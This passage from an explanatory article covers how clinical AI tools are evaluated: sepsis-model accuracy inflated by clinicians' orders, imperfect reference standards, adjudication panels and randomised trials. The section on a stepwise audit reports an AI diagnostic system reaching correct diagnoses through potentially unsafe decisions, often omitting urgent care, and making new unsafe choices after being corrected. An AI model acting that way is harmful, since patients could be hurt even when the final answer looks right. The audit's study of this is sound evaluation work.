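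Running the tool silently before doctors see its warnings avoids this problem, but doctors' actions can still make the tool look more accurate than it is. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and antibiotics. A model that uses those orders as input can raise its score because a doctor is already worried, and the checker will count this as a successful prediction.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy came from this. Theirs is the Michigan study that found the original model no better than a coin toss before treatment or tests began. They examined 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

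| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The last figure in the table is about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so a flag at that stage gave doctors no useful information.

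Hospitals know less about a patient early in a stay, which could explain part of the drop. To test this, the researchers built a simple model that used information such as vital signs and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than the Epic model's, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Missing data therefore probably explains some of the Epic model's decline, and the model's reliance on doctors' behaviour probably explains much of the rest.

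Discarding late scores removes accuracy that came from doctors rather than the model, but it doesn't correct for cases that treatment prevented, which still count as false alarms.

Dutta and colleagues repeated the test on Epic's second version and reported no significant decline. That fairly describes the results when they discarded scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. The second version still seems much better than the first at warning doctors early, though its headline figure overstates how well it does this.

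Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers combine scores. Most studies, including Kamran's, use the highest score from each stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version by that method, but only 0.62 when the researchers judged every score separately. A doctor who sees a score mid-stay doesn't know whether it will be the highest, so the lower figure is closer to the doctor's experience.

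Even the official start time of sepsis can mislead. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that Dutta's hospitals used to train their model. At one alert setting, that model typically gave its warning 3.4 hours before patients met the definition. The two figures come from different patients, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many of the model's "early" warnings would arrive hours after a doctor who knew the whole case would have started antibiotics.

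### When the reference makes mistakes

A reference standard can also be wrong about who is ill. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The tester judges the tool against a reference test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and the two make their mistakes independently.

| | Reference positive | Reference negative |
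|---|---|---|
| Tool flags, patient sick | 720 | 180 |
| Tool flags, patient healthy | 9 | 441 |
| Tool clears, patient sick | 80 | 20 |
| Tool clears, patient healthy | 171 | 8,379 |
| Total | 980 | 9,020 |

The tool flagged 729 of the 980 patients whom the reference classified as sick, so its sensitivity appears to the tester to be 74%, when it is actually 90%. Most of the 251 apparent misses are healthy people whom the tool correctly cleared. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified penalised correct answers in the same way.

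The result is very different if the tool and the reference make the same mistakes. Suppose the tool's 100 missed patients are all among the 200 whom the reference misses, and every healthy person whom the reference wrongly calls sick also gets a flag from the tool. The tool then flags all 980 patients whom the reference calls sick:

| | True value | Measured, independent errors | Measured, shared errors |
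|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 74% | 100% |
| Specificity | 95% | 93% | 96% |

A tester who knows how accurate the reference is can correct the AI system's measured accuracy, as long as the reference's errors are independent of the system's. Suppose the reference flags 2% of healthy people and 80% of sick ones. In any group, the reference should then flag 2% of everyone plus another 78% of the sick, so the tester can estimate how many people are sick from the number flagged.

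1. The reference flagged 980 of the 10,000 patients. Subtracting 200 (2% of 10,000) and dividing by 0.78 gives 1,000 sick patients.
2. It flagged 729 of the 1,350 patients whom the tool flagged. Subtracting 27 (2% of 1,350) and dividing by 0.78 gives 900 sick patients.
3. The tool therefore caught 900 of 1,000, or 90%.

If the errors are shared, the second step starts with 980 instead of 729 and gives about 1,222 sick patients, more than exist. The tester can tell from an impossible answer like this that the errors aren't independent. Milder sharing is more dangerous because the answer is still too high but believable.

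Random errors in the reference can also create false differences in measured accuracy between groups of patients. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that such errors raise a model's measured error rate even if the model itself is no less accurate. It cites a study of standard chest X-ray collections in which the labels were least reliable for the oldest patients. A tester comparing age groups could therefore blame the tool for errors in the labels and conclude that it works badly for old people.

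### Panels and adjudication

The usual remedy for an unreliable expert is to ask several experts. If three specialists are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. People with similar training share some mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. Panels are expensive, and several experts labelled all the data and reached a consensus in only 12 of the 77 studies that Poiron and colleagues examined.

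Many panels send difficult cases to a senior specialist, a step called adjudication. If they send only the cases where the tool and the reference disagree, the adjudicator will never see the errors the two share. The adjudicator should also review a random sample of the cases where they agree, without seeing the tool's output.

Adjudication produces an answer to check against, but it can't make a disputed question objective. Specialists who disagree about what counts as sepsis, as Epic and its critics did over billing codes, would choose different answers from the same chart. It is then more honest to report a tool's accuracy under each definition, as Dutta's team did.

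### Right diagnosis, unsafe route

A tool that makes a series of recommendations can reach the right final answer after giving dangerous advice. It might fail to recommend a clot-preventing drug on a patient's first day in hospital, then correctly diagnose a heart attack on the day the patient leaves. A test that compares only the final diagnosis with the record would score the tool as fully correct.

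Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, audited an AI system's decisions at each stage of 300 patient cases. They split the cases into 1,298 checkpoints and gave the system only the evidence available at each one. The system then recommended tests and treatments and advised whether to send the patient home. Clinicians rated a sample of 1,372 of these decisions for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). A rating of 2 or more counted as potentially unsafe.

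| | Chinese hospital | American hospital | Published teaching cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 96 | 96 | 108 |
| Average checkpoints per case | 4.8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Acceptable final diagnoses reached through a potentially unsafe decision | 55.2% | 76.2% | 39.6% |
| Acceptable final diagnoses reached through a clinically unacceptable decision | 24.8% | 51.0% | 24.3% |

The differences between the columns are hard to interpret because longer cases give a system more chances to make a mistake, and data restrictions kept the strongest models out of the American cases. The estimates are also imprecise, with the Chinese figure of 55.2% plausibly anywhere from 43% to 67%. But strong models have the problem too. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its Chinese cases, and 35.2% of those involved a potentially unsafe decision during the case. The most common failure was leaving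 out something urgent.

No patient received the AI's advice, so the raters judged what could have happened. They knew the final diagnosis, which makes earlier mistakes look more obvious, although they were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. The audit also has no matching figure for the doctors who treated these patients, so it can't show whether the AI systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

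Raters found it hard to agree on harm. In a pilot, ten raters judged whether the same 50 errors could cause moderate or severe harm, and their agreement was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the main audit, three people rated each decision separately and the middle score counted. If their scores were far apart, a senior physician decided. Senior physicians also reviewed a random tenth of the other decisions. A language model rating the same kind of decisions judged 50% potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians, so a hospital that relied only on automated rating, which is much cheaper, would get a very different result.

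Chen, Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens after someone catches a mistake. Simply telling the system to reconsider fixed the error in 24.8% of 150 cases, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed it in 73.6%. But within two checkpoints, the system made a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision in 30.2% of the cases with an explanation and 19.7% of those without one, which a checker who stopped once the original error was fixed would have missed.

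### Randomised trials

A randomised trial measures whether people do better when a tool is in use, whereas the methods above all estimate whether the tool is right. Researchers randomly choose which patients, wards or doctors get the tool, then compare the two groups' outcomes. They don't need to know whether each warning was correct. The trial also includes people's reactions to the tool, so a case of sepsis that a warning prevents counts in the tool's favour.

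In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2024, Arabi and colleagues tested a sepsis alert on 60,055 patients in 45 wards of five Saudi Arabian hospitals. The alert ran on every ward from the start, but staff couldn't see it until their ward's turn, which was set at random. After statistical adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. The trial shows that a sepsis warning can save lives, which no AUC could have established, but it isn't evidence that Epic's model does, because the alert used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state. The main caveat is that the trial overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment for changes over time.

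Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI did not make screening less safe.

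Trials can also show that an accurate tool doesn't help. The FDA's Chen and colleagues describe reader studies, in which clinicians do the same task with and without a tool. Goh and colleagues ran a randomised version in 2024 with 50 doctors and GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Doctors with access to it scored 76% on written cases and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone did much better than either group, so testing only the model would have suggested a large benefit that the doctors did not get. Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite a later trial in which a more structured way of working with AI did improve diagnosis.

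Randomisation doesn't remove the selective labels problem. In one trial, a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in only a random share of cases, but nobody could observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied new statistical methods for this situation to the trial and found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. D'Amour (2025) discusses their methods in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

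### When a trial is impossible

Some outcomes are too rare for a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall in the death rate, from 3% to 2.55%, researchers would need about 21,000 patients in each group. A small hospital could not recruit that many, and no airline could fly enough hours to compare mid-air collisions with and without a better altimeter. A vendor may also replace its model several times before a long trial ends.

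In other cases a trial would be unethical. An army can't choose at random which buildings to strike, and a hospital shouldn't withhold a warning that doctors have good reason to believe saves lives. But if a hospital can't introduce a new tool everywhere at once, it can randomize the order in which wards get it, as the Saudi hospitals did, without making anyone wait longer than necessary.

A hospital that already uses a tool can compare patients just above and just below its alert threshold. If the alert sounds at a score of 6, only patients who reach 6 trigger a warning, but those whose highest score was 5 are probably about as sick. Fewer deaths among the patients who reached 6 would suggest that the warning helped. The comparison applies only to borderline patients, and the hospital would need a large number of them.
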